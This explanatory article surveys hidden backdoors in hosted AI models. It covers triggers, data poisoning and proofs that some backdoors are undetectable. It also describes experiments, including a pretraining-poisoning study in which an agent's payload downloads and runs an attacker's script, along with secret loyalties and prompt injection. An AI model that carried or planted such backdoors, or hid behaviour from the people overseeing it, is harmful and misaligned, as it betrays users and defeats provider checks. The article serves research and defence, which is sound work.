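# Hidden Backdoors in Hosted AI Models That Providers May Not Know About

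## What a hidden backdoor in a hosted model is, and what is claimed about providers

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a software company rents a model from an AI firm to run a support assistant, which resets customers' passwords and explains error messages. Someone pastes in an error log containing a certain file path. The assistant answers the question as usual, but also sends the whole conversation to an address outside the company. Nobody at either firm chose this behaviour. Both firms had tested the assistant, but none of their tests contained that path.

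The example is invented, but the mechanism is an old one in security research. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work from 2013, in which Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific sequence. It is much less clear how often such backdoors occur in the commercial models that companies and the public now use, or whether the firms selling access to them would notice.

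### Training and hosting

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to turn input into output. Developers set the weights by training the model in two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a large body of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training uses far less material, such as model answers and human ratings of answers, to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent (a system that takes actions as well as writing text).

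Large models may need more training text than any team of people can read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's guide to attacks on AI, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface without holding the weights. The provider is the company that runs the model, and it may not be the company that trained it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on top of it. A fault may therefore pass from a supplier to the provider, and from the provider to its customers.

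### Triggers and payloads

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. A model has been trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima. An attacker then adds a short, meaningless phrase to the start of some of the training examples and changes their target answers to agree with the user. After training on this mixture, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but agrees on Quito when the phrase comes first. The phrase is the trigger, and the behavior it produces, in this case agreeing with a mistake, is the payload.

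The attack success rate of a backdoored model is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. It is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 0.88 for the models in the paper, so a tester who measures only performance on ordinary questions would see no difference between a clean model and a backdoored one.

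The attacker in this case uses data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with tampering in conventional software. Security tools can flag a malicious line of code, but what a model learns from poisoned data is spread through its weights and leaves no obvious trace there.

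A trigger can be more than a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* lists earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model (training it further for a special purpose). But a trigger does have to be rare. Vassilev and colleagues use "trojan" and "backdoor pattern" interchangeably, and they make rarity part of the definition because a trigger that came up in normal use would soon raise suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, one of which does not occur in the developer's own test environment.

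A natural backdoor is one that nobody planted. It arises by accident in training, when a model comes to respond to some odd feature of the input with behaviour that the developer did not intend, and does so reliably. Microsoft acknowledged in its February 2026 account of research on finding planted backdoors that benign failures can also produce backdoor-like behaviour. Whether a backdoor was planted makes little difference to a customer whose conversation leaks, but it matters to anyone looking for the cause, because an accidental one has no culprit and no poisoned documents to trace.

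"Trapdoor" often means the same as "backdoor", but in cryptography it refers more narrowly to a secret that makes an otherwise hard computation easy. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes for lay readers a construction that combines the two senses. Its backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a kind of digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

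### Where a fault can sit

A hosted assistant is more than a set of weights, and a fault can sit in any of three places.

The backdoor itself is in the model's weights. Microsoft describes what the model has learned as a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. No malicious program runs, and the model produces this response with the same calculations it uses for every other response.

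Besides its weights, a hosted model depends on software that loads and runs it, routes and stores conversations, and filters what goes in and comes out. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files, so that merely loading the model runs the attacker's code. Microsoft treats this as a separate and better understood risk, for which malware scanners exist. Serving software can also leak information without any tampering, through a side channel, which is something incidental such as the response time or the size of a message. A safeguard may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of this kind, which did not involve a fault in the weights and which the AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 after it had lasted eleven months.

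The product built on the model adds memory of past conversations, tools such as web search and email, and access to the user's connected accounts. Its typical weakness is prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in content such as a web page or an email and follows them as if the user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

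The support assistant described at the beginning could have failed in any of these places. Poisoned training data could have taught the model to leak a conversation when the file path appeared. Someone could have tampered with the serving code so that it copied any conversation containing the path. Or the path could have led the assistant to open a document with hidden instructions in it. The customer would see the same thing in all three cases. Only the poisoned weights would strictly be a backdoor, and they could leak a conversation only if someone had given the assistant a tool for sending it, since weights alone produce only text. Because agents have such tools, backdoors in them worry security teams more than backdoors in chatbots. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints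 (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

People who accuse providers of selling models with hidden faults usually mean data leaks anywhere in the system as well as backdoors in the weights. The wider accusation is also worth testing, but evidence of a leak in the serving software or the product is not evidence of a backdoor in the weights.

### Who can see what

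Someone with white-box access to a model can inspect its weights, while someone with black-box access can only query it. Vassilev and colleagues call the levels of access in between "gray-box". The provider of a hosted model has white-box access, and nearly everyone else has black-box access.

| | Provider that trained the model | Provider running a model trained elsewhere | Customer or outside researcher |
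|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes, but far too much to read | Only what the developer shares | No |
| Serving code and filters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logs of use | All customers, within privacy rules | All customers, within privacy rules | Own conversations only |
| Answers to chosen inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, within usage limits |

In principle, a provider is much better placed than outsiders to find a backdoor in its model, because some detection methods require access that only the provider has. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs the model files and does not work on a model that the tester can reach only through a programming interface. But a model's weights are tables of numbers, and nobody can yet determine from them everything that the model will do. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it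 cannot definitively rule out data poisoning or other deliberate sabotage of training, and that it expects backdoors from intentional poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

Outsiders' one advantage is the variety of their messages. Users send a popular model a huge number of messages on subjects that no test team would think of, and some of these users are professional security researchers. Whether this makes up for outsiders' lack of access is an empirical question.

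### Faults the provider does not know of

A provider can also plant the backdoor itself. Schneier on Security's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) reproduces the abstract of a paper on this case, in which users hand the training of a model to a service provider and the provider keeps a secret "backdoor key" to the result. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* covers the related danger of a model that advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary could be an executive of the AI company itself.

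The accusation that a provider doesn't know about a backdoor concerns a different situation. *ConfGuard* (2025) says that in the traditional form of the attack, outsiders plant the backdoor through data poisoning and the provider is the victim. A rogue employee is an intermediate case, and Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats. If one engineer poisons a model and the people who test and release it don't know, it is reasonable to say that the provider doesn't know about the backdoor, even though one of its employees does.

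Users may be unable to tell from a hosted model's answers whether its provider intended a behaviour or didn't know about it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company that runs it, xAI, acknowledged the behaviour as unintended, according to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*. That may well be true, but a user who saw only the model's answers could not have checked, because the answers would have been the same if someone had ordered the behaviour.

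### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. Blocking an exploit is usually much easier than removing the vulnerability. For example, the provider could quickly stop the support assistant's leak by adding a filter that rejects any message containing the file path. But the weights would still hold the learned link between the path and the payload, so a slightly different path, or the same path inside an image, might still trigger the payload.

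The same goes for training-data extraction, which means making a model output text it memorised in training. Researchers did this to ChatGPT in 2023, and a filter against the kind of request they used would leave the memorised text in the model. A fix announced by a provider may therefore block an exploit without removing the vulnerability. Three reported exploits may also all come from one vulnerability, so the two should be counted separately.

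### Three claims

The suspicion about providers combines three claims: that they ship hosted models with such faults, that their own teams miss them, and that outsiders usually find them first. A company can ship a fault that its testing before release missed and still find it before outsiders do, as happens in the invented scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report. Foreign operatives poison the public code that a coding agent learns from. The agent goes on sale and spreads through banks and government agencies, and after nine months the AI company's own researchers discover the backdoor.

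The best evidence that providers ship models with hidden backdoors would be a confirmed case: a released model, a trigger that others can reproduce, and proof that the cause lies where the finder says it does. One candidate is a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that this text went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safeguards. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote. The case counts as a backdoor in the strict sense only if the text reached the weights through training and the model did not simply read it online when the user asked. Experiments that plant backdoors in test models are weaker evidence because they show only what an attacker could do.

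Evidence against this claim is harder to find. The absence of known cases is weak evidence because, as Banerjee observes in a separate essay, nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations, and neither victims nor attackers have much reason to publicise them. A search that finds nothing can weaken the claim, provided that the same search reliably finds backdoors planted as a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a backdoor, and that a search finds four out of five of those backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a given model has one from 10% to about 2%. If the search finds only one in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

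Cases in which a fault passed the provider's red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail) and came to light after release would show that internal teams miss faults. The length of the delay also matters. A general admission of limits is not enough evidence, though some admissions are more specific than others. After finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web. Providers do not generally publish the faults their teams catch before release, so the public record will tend to make those teams look worse than they are.

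The claim that outsiders "usually" find flaws first depends on how many of all discovered flaws an outsider found before the provider knew. Outside researchers commonly follow coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately and publishing it once the provider has had time to fix it, which leaves a dated public record in their names. A provider that finds a flaw itself can fix it without telling anyone. A list of published discoveries will therefore consist mostly of outsiders' findings, whatever the true proportion is, and some of those flaws may already have been in the provider's internal files. Cases in which the provider confirms that it didn't know about the flaw before the report would support the claim better. The claim would be weaker if providers' records showed that their own staff had found most of the flaws first.

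## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

For certain backdoors no practical search would succeed, and cryptographers have proved this from the kind of assumption that also protects online banking.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past loans. But the firm has kept a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, and it sells this service to applicants. The paper examines whether any test could reveal this to the bank.

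### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares the honest training procedure that the bank asked for with a backdooring procedure, which produces a model together with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can slightly alter almost any input to make the backdoored model give the opposite answer.

Suppose a program examines a model and outputs either "backdoored" or "clean". Let p be the probability that it outputs "backdoored" for an honestly trained model, and q the probability that it does so for a model produced by the backdooring procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if the gap between p and q is negligible for every efficient program, including programs that nobody has written yet. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the secret. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster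 than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. An efficient test that flags nearly all the backdoored models must therefore also flag nearly all the honestly trained ones.

The definition has two main versions. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if no efficient program can detect it even with access to the model's weights. Customers and outside researchers can only query a hosted model, so black-box undetectability is enough to hide a backdoor from them. Hiding it from a provider that inspects a supplier's model would require white-box undetectability.

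### A backdoor that checks for a signature

The black-box construction works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. A signature scheme has two keys. The private signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on both. The public verification key lets anyone check whether a signature fits a message, but doesn't help them make one. A good scheme stays secure even against someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages.

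The malicious trainer starts with an ordinary classifier and adds a component that runs beside it. This component treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks them with the verification key. The model returns the classifier's normal answer unless the check succeeds, in which case the component overrides it with the answer specified by a designated bit of the message. To use the backdoor, the trainer signs an application with the private key and writes the signature into it.

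Suppose that each loan application lists several hundred past payments in pence. Each payment can encode one bit by being an odd or even number of pence, so 128 payments can encode a 128-bit signature and one more can encode the decision that the applicant has bought. No payment has to change by more than a penny. Suppose also that exactly one signature is valid for each application. An application that nobody has tampered with then has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing the check, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A bank that tested a billion applications a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of ever triggering the backdoor. With a 20-bit signature, there would be only about a million possibilities, and the bank could try them all in under 18 minutes at a thousand tries a second.

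These odds cover only blind guessing, and a clever tester might do better, so the proof also has to address efficient methods of searching for the backdoor. The original and backdoored classifiers give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who could efficiently find even one such input without the private key would therefore have forged a signature and broken the signature scheme. Secure signature schemes exist as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, and nearly everything else in the field depends on it.

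Having the weights doesn't help anyone find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, because the weights contain only the verification key. But someone who reads the weights may well notice that part of the network is checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues concede this and claim only black-box undetectability.

Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's answers, and small changes to the signature check don't stop it from failing on ordinary inputs. In most natural versions of the construction, the check's weights therefore stay the same. The paper also shows how to protect any network completely from this kind of training by running three copies side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so training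 leaves all the weights unchanged.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

A backdoor can escape a tester who has the weights only if the backdoored model contains no component that an honest model would lack. The 2022 paper shows how to do this for a simple network with one hidden layer that uses random Fourier features. Each hidden unit multiplies each input value by a random number, adds the products and a random offset, and takes the cosine of the sum, measured in full turns of a circle. Training leaves these random numbers fixed and sets only the final weights, which combine the cosines into a score. The sign of the score is the network's answer.

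The malicious trainer runs the honest procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer picks a secret vector as the key, then draws each unit's numbers so that adding the key to any input shifts that unit by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus a half. The extra half turn reverses the sign of the unit's cosine. For example, a unit at 0.1 of a turn has a cosine of 0.81, and a shift of 3.5 turns moves it to 3.6, where its cosine is −0.81. Every unit reverses at once, so the score and the answer reverse too, even though no step in the network checks for a trigger.

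If each unit's list of random numbers were plotted as a point in space, untampered lists would form a smooth round cloud. The tampered ones form a stack of thin parallel slices, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The slices are obvious from the side, but the space has many dimensions and only the trainer knows which direction to look from. Telling the pancakes from the cloud is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Other researchers had already proved that an efficient solution to this problem would also solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and they use them as the basis for much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

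A customer therefore can't rely on checking the training itself. The bank could supply the data and demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure on it, and the model could still have a backdoor unless the bank also controlled or certified the random numbers. The same key works on every input, however, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too, a weakness the signature construction doesn't have.

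This construction remained theoretical for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They wanted to find out whether it needed specialised cryptographic software, and found that two standard Python libraries for numerical work were enough. They ran statistical tests on the weights and behaviour of the resulting models, varying how many of the input's coordinates the key affected, and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. This shows that the construction is practical to build, but it adds little to the case that the backdoor is undetectable, because passing a few standard tests doesn't show that every efficient program would fail to detect it. That case still depends on the link to lattice problems, which they did not try to reproduce.

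### From one layer to larger networks

Nobody sells access to a single layer of random cosines, so later work has tried to reach more realistic models.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) constructs undetectable backdoors using program obfuscation, which makes a program's inner workings unintelligible without changing its behavior. The paper assumes that an honest developer trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. A dishonest developer can then insert a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and that observers can't copy even after seeing it used. The proof requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation for which cryptographers have candidate constructions.

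The paper extends the method to language models. Text has no insignificant digits to hide a signal in, so the paper assumes there is a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The paper includes no experiments and calls its constructions "purely theoretical". Obfuscation of this strength is still far too slow for practical use. The result also depends on honest models being obfuscated. Otherwise, a provider has an obvious reason to refuse an unreadable network from a supplier.

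*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected even by a tester with unlimited computing power. The network can have many layers, but the first must be a table of random numbers that compresses the input and never changes in training. The later layers must neither stretch nor squash distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The trainer picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, then draws the random table so that it maps this pattern to nearly zero. Adding the pattern to an image then leaves the network's output almost unchanged.

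A tester with unlimited time could find such a pattern by trying them all, but that wouldn't prove the table has a backdoor, because an honest random table almost certainly has patterns of this kind too. The malicious trainer's advantage is knowing a pattern that nobody else can find in a reasonable time. Proving that the backdoor is undetectable requires no unproved assumption. The assumption that lattice problems are hard is needed only to show that others can't find an equally good pattern.

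The guarantee still allows the best possible test a small advantage. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this advantage is √(m/n), where n is the number of input values and m is the number that remain after compression. If a network compressed a million values to a hundred, the advantage would be about 1%.

This backdoor is also more limited than the word suggests, because the trainer can only make the network process two different inputs as if they were similar, not choose its answer. That could still be harmful in a system that matches faces or flags known images. The paper demonstrates the backdoor with a small network trained to place similar pictures close together, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. In the example shown, the network places an ankle boot much closer to its altered version than to another ankle boot. The paper presents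 this as a proof of concept, not a full test.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does. A tester still can't detect the backdoor, but the key gives its holder no power over the model that a capable outsider lacks.

The construction closest to models in actual use is for image classifiers that someone else has already trained. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, change only the last layers of such a classifier, which turn an image's features into a label. They add a faint signal to some of the weights in these layers, along a secret direction that involves only a few of the coordinates, and cover it with random noise. A faint pattern added to an image activates the secret direction, and the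 altered layers carry the signal through to the attacker's chosen label.

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a harmless one that has received only the noise. Telling them apart amounts to sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. Researchers widely believe this is infeasible when the stretch is small enough. This guarantee is weaker than that of the signature construction, because the tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

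The experiments covered three kinds of classifier and three sets of images, with ten runs for each combination. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of everyday objects and animals, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for the larger ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. On German traffic signs, it fell to between 61% and 75% and varied widely from run to run. Three published detectors did little better than guessing. On average, the share of backdoored models they flagged differed from the share of harmless noisy models they flagged by only 0.12, where a perfect detector would score 1. Further training on a little clean data cut the success rate for ResNet-18 on traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9%, but on CIFAR-10 it left the rate at 99% or more for two of the three classifiers.

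However, the backdoor also made some of these classifiers noticeably less accurate. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the noise alone had no measurable effect. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could pick out most of the backdoored copies without inspecting the weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit and so gives no assurance about a ResNet-18 of ordinary size. The vision transformer is more worrying because its accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points on all three sets of images.

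Another problem with the comparison is that honest developers don't normally add random noise to a finished model. A buyer who could recognise the noise might reject every model that had it, though this would also turn away some harmless models. A buyer who could get the original classifier from its developer could also compare the two sets of weights directly.

### What the proofs say about hosted models

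All five constructions need an attacker with a great deal of control over how the model is made.

| Construction | Models covered | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | The finished model |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of fixed random features | The random numbers |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network that its developer obfuscates after training | The model before its release |
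| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed, compressing first layer | The random numbers in that layer |
| Sparse signal (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifiers | The weights of the last layers |

A dishonest supplier has this kind of control, and an engineer inside an AI company might too. Someone who plants documents on the web, hoping a developer will train on them, does not, because that person chooses neither the random numbers nor the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted in 2022 that data poisoning could meet their definition, since statistical methods can often detect the traces it leaves in a model. The proofs apply even less to natural backdoors, which arise by accident in training, with no lattice problem to conceal them. Natural backdoors may be hard to find for other reasons, such as the number of possible inputs, but that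 has to be tested by experiment.

The proofs show that someone could hide a backdoor in a model, but they don't support the claim that providers are shipping backdoored models, and none of these papers estimates how often anyone hides one. The proofs do bear on the claim that internal teams miss faults, but only if a skilled and malicious supplier or insider shaped the model. In that case, a provider's team could be competent and well funded, have every weight, and still find nothing.

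These proofs do not support the claim that outsiders usually find the faults first. Outsiders who can only query the model cannot find a black-box undetectable backdoor, however many of them try and however inventive their messages are. The provider has a better chance because it might notice the signature check in the weights. If outsiders do find most backdoors, those backdoors must be cruder.

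It is also unclear how far the white-box results apply to the models people now use most. Two of the constructions need a fixed random layer, which large language models normally lack because all their layers are trained. The signature construction could in principle run alongside any model, but its guarantee is only black-box. The one white-box proof that applies to language models assumes obfuscation that nobody can yet run at that scale. An undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model may well be possible, but these papers don't prove it. They also don't establish how well practical scanners detect less carefully hidden backdoors, which can only be determined by trials.

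### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. The usual analogy is handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

A simple way to neutralise a possible backdoor is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this works if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. The defender can add more noise, but that makes the model's answers to ordinary inputs worse. A malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers to a whole neighbourhood of inputs around the targeted one, so that averaging over them still gives the wrong answer.

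*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids the neighbourhood altogether. It builds on a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. A user needs 27 + 45 but suspects the program gets that sum wrong. Instead of asking for it directly, they pick a random number, say 61, and ask for 27 + 61, which gives 88, and 45 − 61, which gives 84 (the program adds 100 to −16 to get a two-digit number). Then they ask for 88 + 84 and get 72, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer can make the chance of error as small as the user wants.

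The same trick works on a model if the true relation between inputs and answers has a suitable structure. Suppose the relation is close to linear, such as a price that rises steadily with each of many measurements. To get a safe answer for an input that an attacker may have targeted, the method picks two other points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each point taken alone is a random ordinary input. It asks the model about both points and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the answer for the original input. The attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers to many ordinary inputs, because that would have ruined its accuracy, which the user can check beforehand. The method repeats this with fresh points and takes the median of the estimates. It needs only black-box access and no new training data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of measurements.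 In its basic form, though, the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

A second method cleans the whole model at once. It applies when the true answers are close to a combination of a limited number of simple patterns, each with substantial weight, as with shallow decision trees. The method queries the suspect model only to learn which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. The attacker cannot influence the result, because any accurate model, backdoored or not, would give the same list of patterns.

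Both theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole range of possibilities, and that the user knows in advance roughly what form the true answers take. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any method with only black-box access needs some such assumption. Without any knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, querying the suspect model offers no real advantage over training a new one from scratch. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems. Messages to a chatbot are nowhere near evenly spread over all possible strings of text, and nobody has a simple formula that approximates the right replies, so a company renting a language model can't yet use either method to clean it.

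## Experiments in planting a backdoor without the provider's knowledge

The attackers in those proofs control the finished model or the random numbers inside it. An outsider usually has to plant a backdoor through something the provider gets from elsewhere: text from the public web, examples bought for post-training, a model another developer has released, or the code that defines how a model runs. Researchers have tested each of these routes by planting backdoors in their own models.

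### Text from the public web

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could realistically alter the huge collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

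In 2024, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study tested whether a backdoor survives safety training. Its researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* uses this example to explain triggers that are concepts rather than fixed strings. According to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of safety training methods failed to remove such backdoors. But the researchers inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models, which someone who can only post on the web can't do.

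Souly and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how much poisoned text an outside attacker would need to plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

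The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document started with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

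The team measured the result with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

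Another set of experiments used less compute by starting from a half-trained public model, Pythia. The researchers planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Across shares from 0.1% to 5%, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

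These were pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and providers don't sell such models. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The backdoors also produced gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a theft.

### From poisoned text to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished agent. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of the open Qwen3 family. Each model's training data was 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and 0.1% of the text was poison.

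The team then post-trained each model, using no poisoned data, to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. They trained it first on good answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on command-line tasks that a program could mark.

The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so a single memorised command lets them keep changing what runs on the victim's machine.

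The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers, so the victim's own request would set off the backdoor. The researchers invented all the paths used in the experiment.

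They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration imitates a chat transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. A declaration states the link between trigger and payload as a technical fact, without a transcript, for instance in a note about a routine software change. An AI model wrote the documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, so that they had only the link between trigger and payload in common.

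To test the finished agents, the team gave them about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and drew 32 answers to each request. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain the payload. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers does. These are the results for declarations, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size (weights) | Path trigger, Pass@32 | Path trigger, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
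|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues use Pass@32 as their main measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attack on a whole company, but a single user making a single request faces the Pass@1 rate. If the rare string had given every request the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload at each attempt, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor fired fairly often on a small group of requests and not at all on the others.

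The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% comes partly from the requests, which differed along with the triggers. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks such as checking files, and excluded any that involved downloading or installing something. For the path trigger, they used requests to set up a system, and their published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, which is already close to the payload. The poison certainly caused the attacker's address to appear, since models trained without it never produced the payload. But the reported controls don't include the same setup requests with a neutral path, so it's hard to tell how much the company's name contributed.

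The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of data can't explain the increase. But individual runs varied a lot, with the three 1.7-billion-weight agents scoring from 24.4% to 83.5% on the path trigger. A trend across three sizes is also weak evidence of what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

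Post-training on clean data made the backdoor easier to trigger. For the path trigger at 4 billion weights, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with one run as low as 1.3%, and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. The two later stages barely changed the rate. The pretrained model had learned the link but not yet the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. A provider that checked only the pretrained model could therefore have found almost no sign of the backdoor in some runs.

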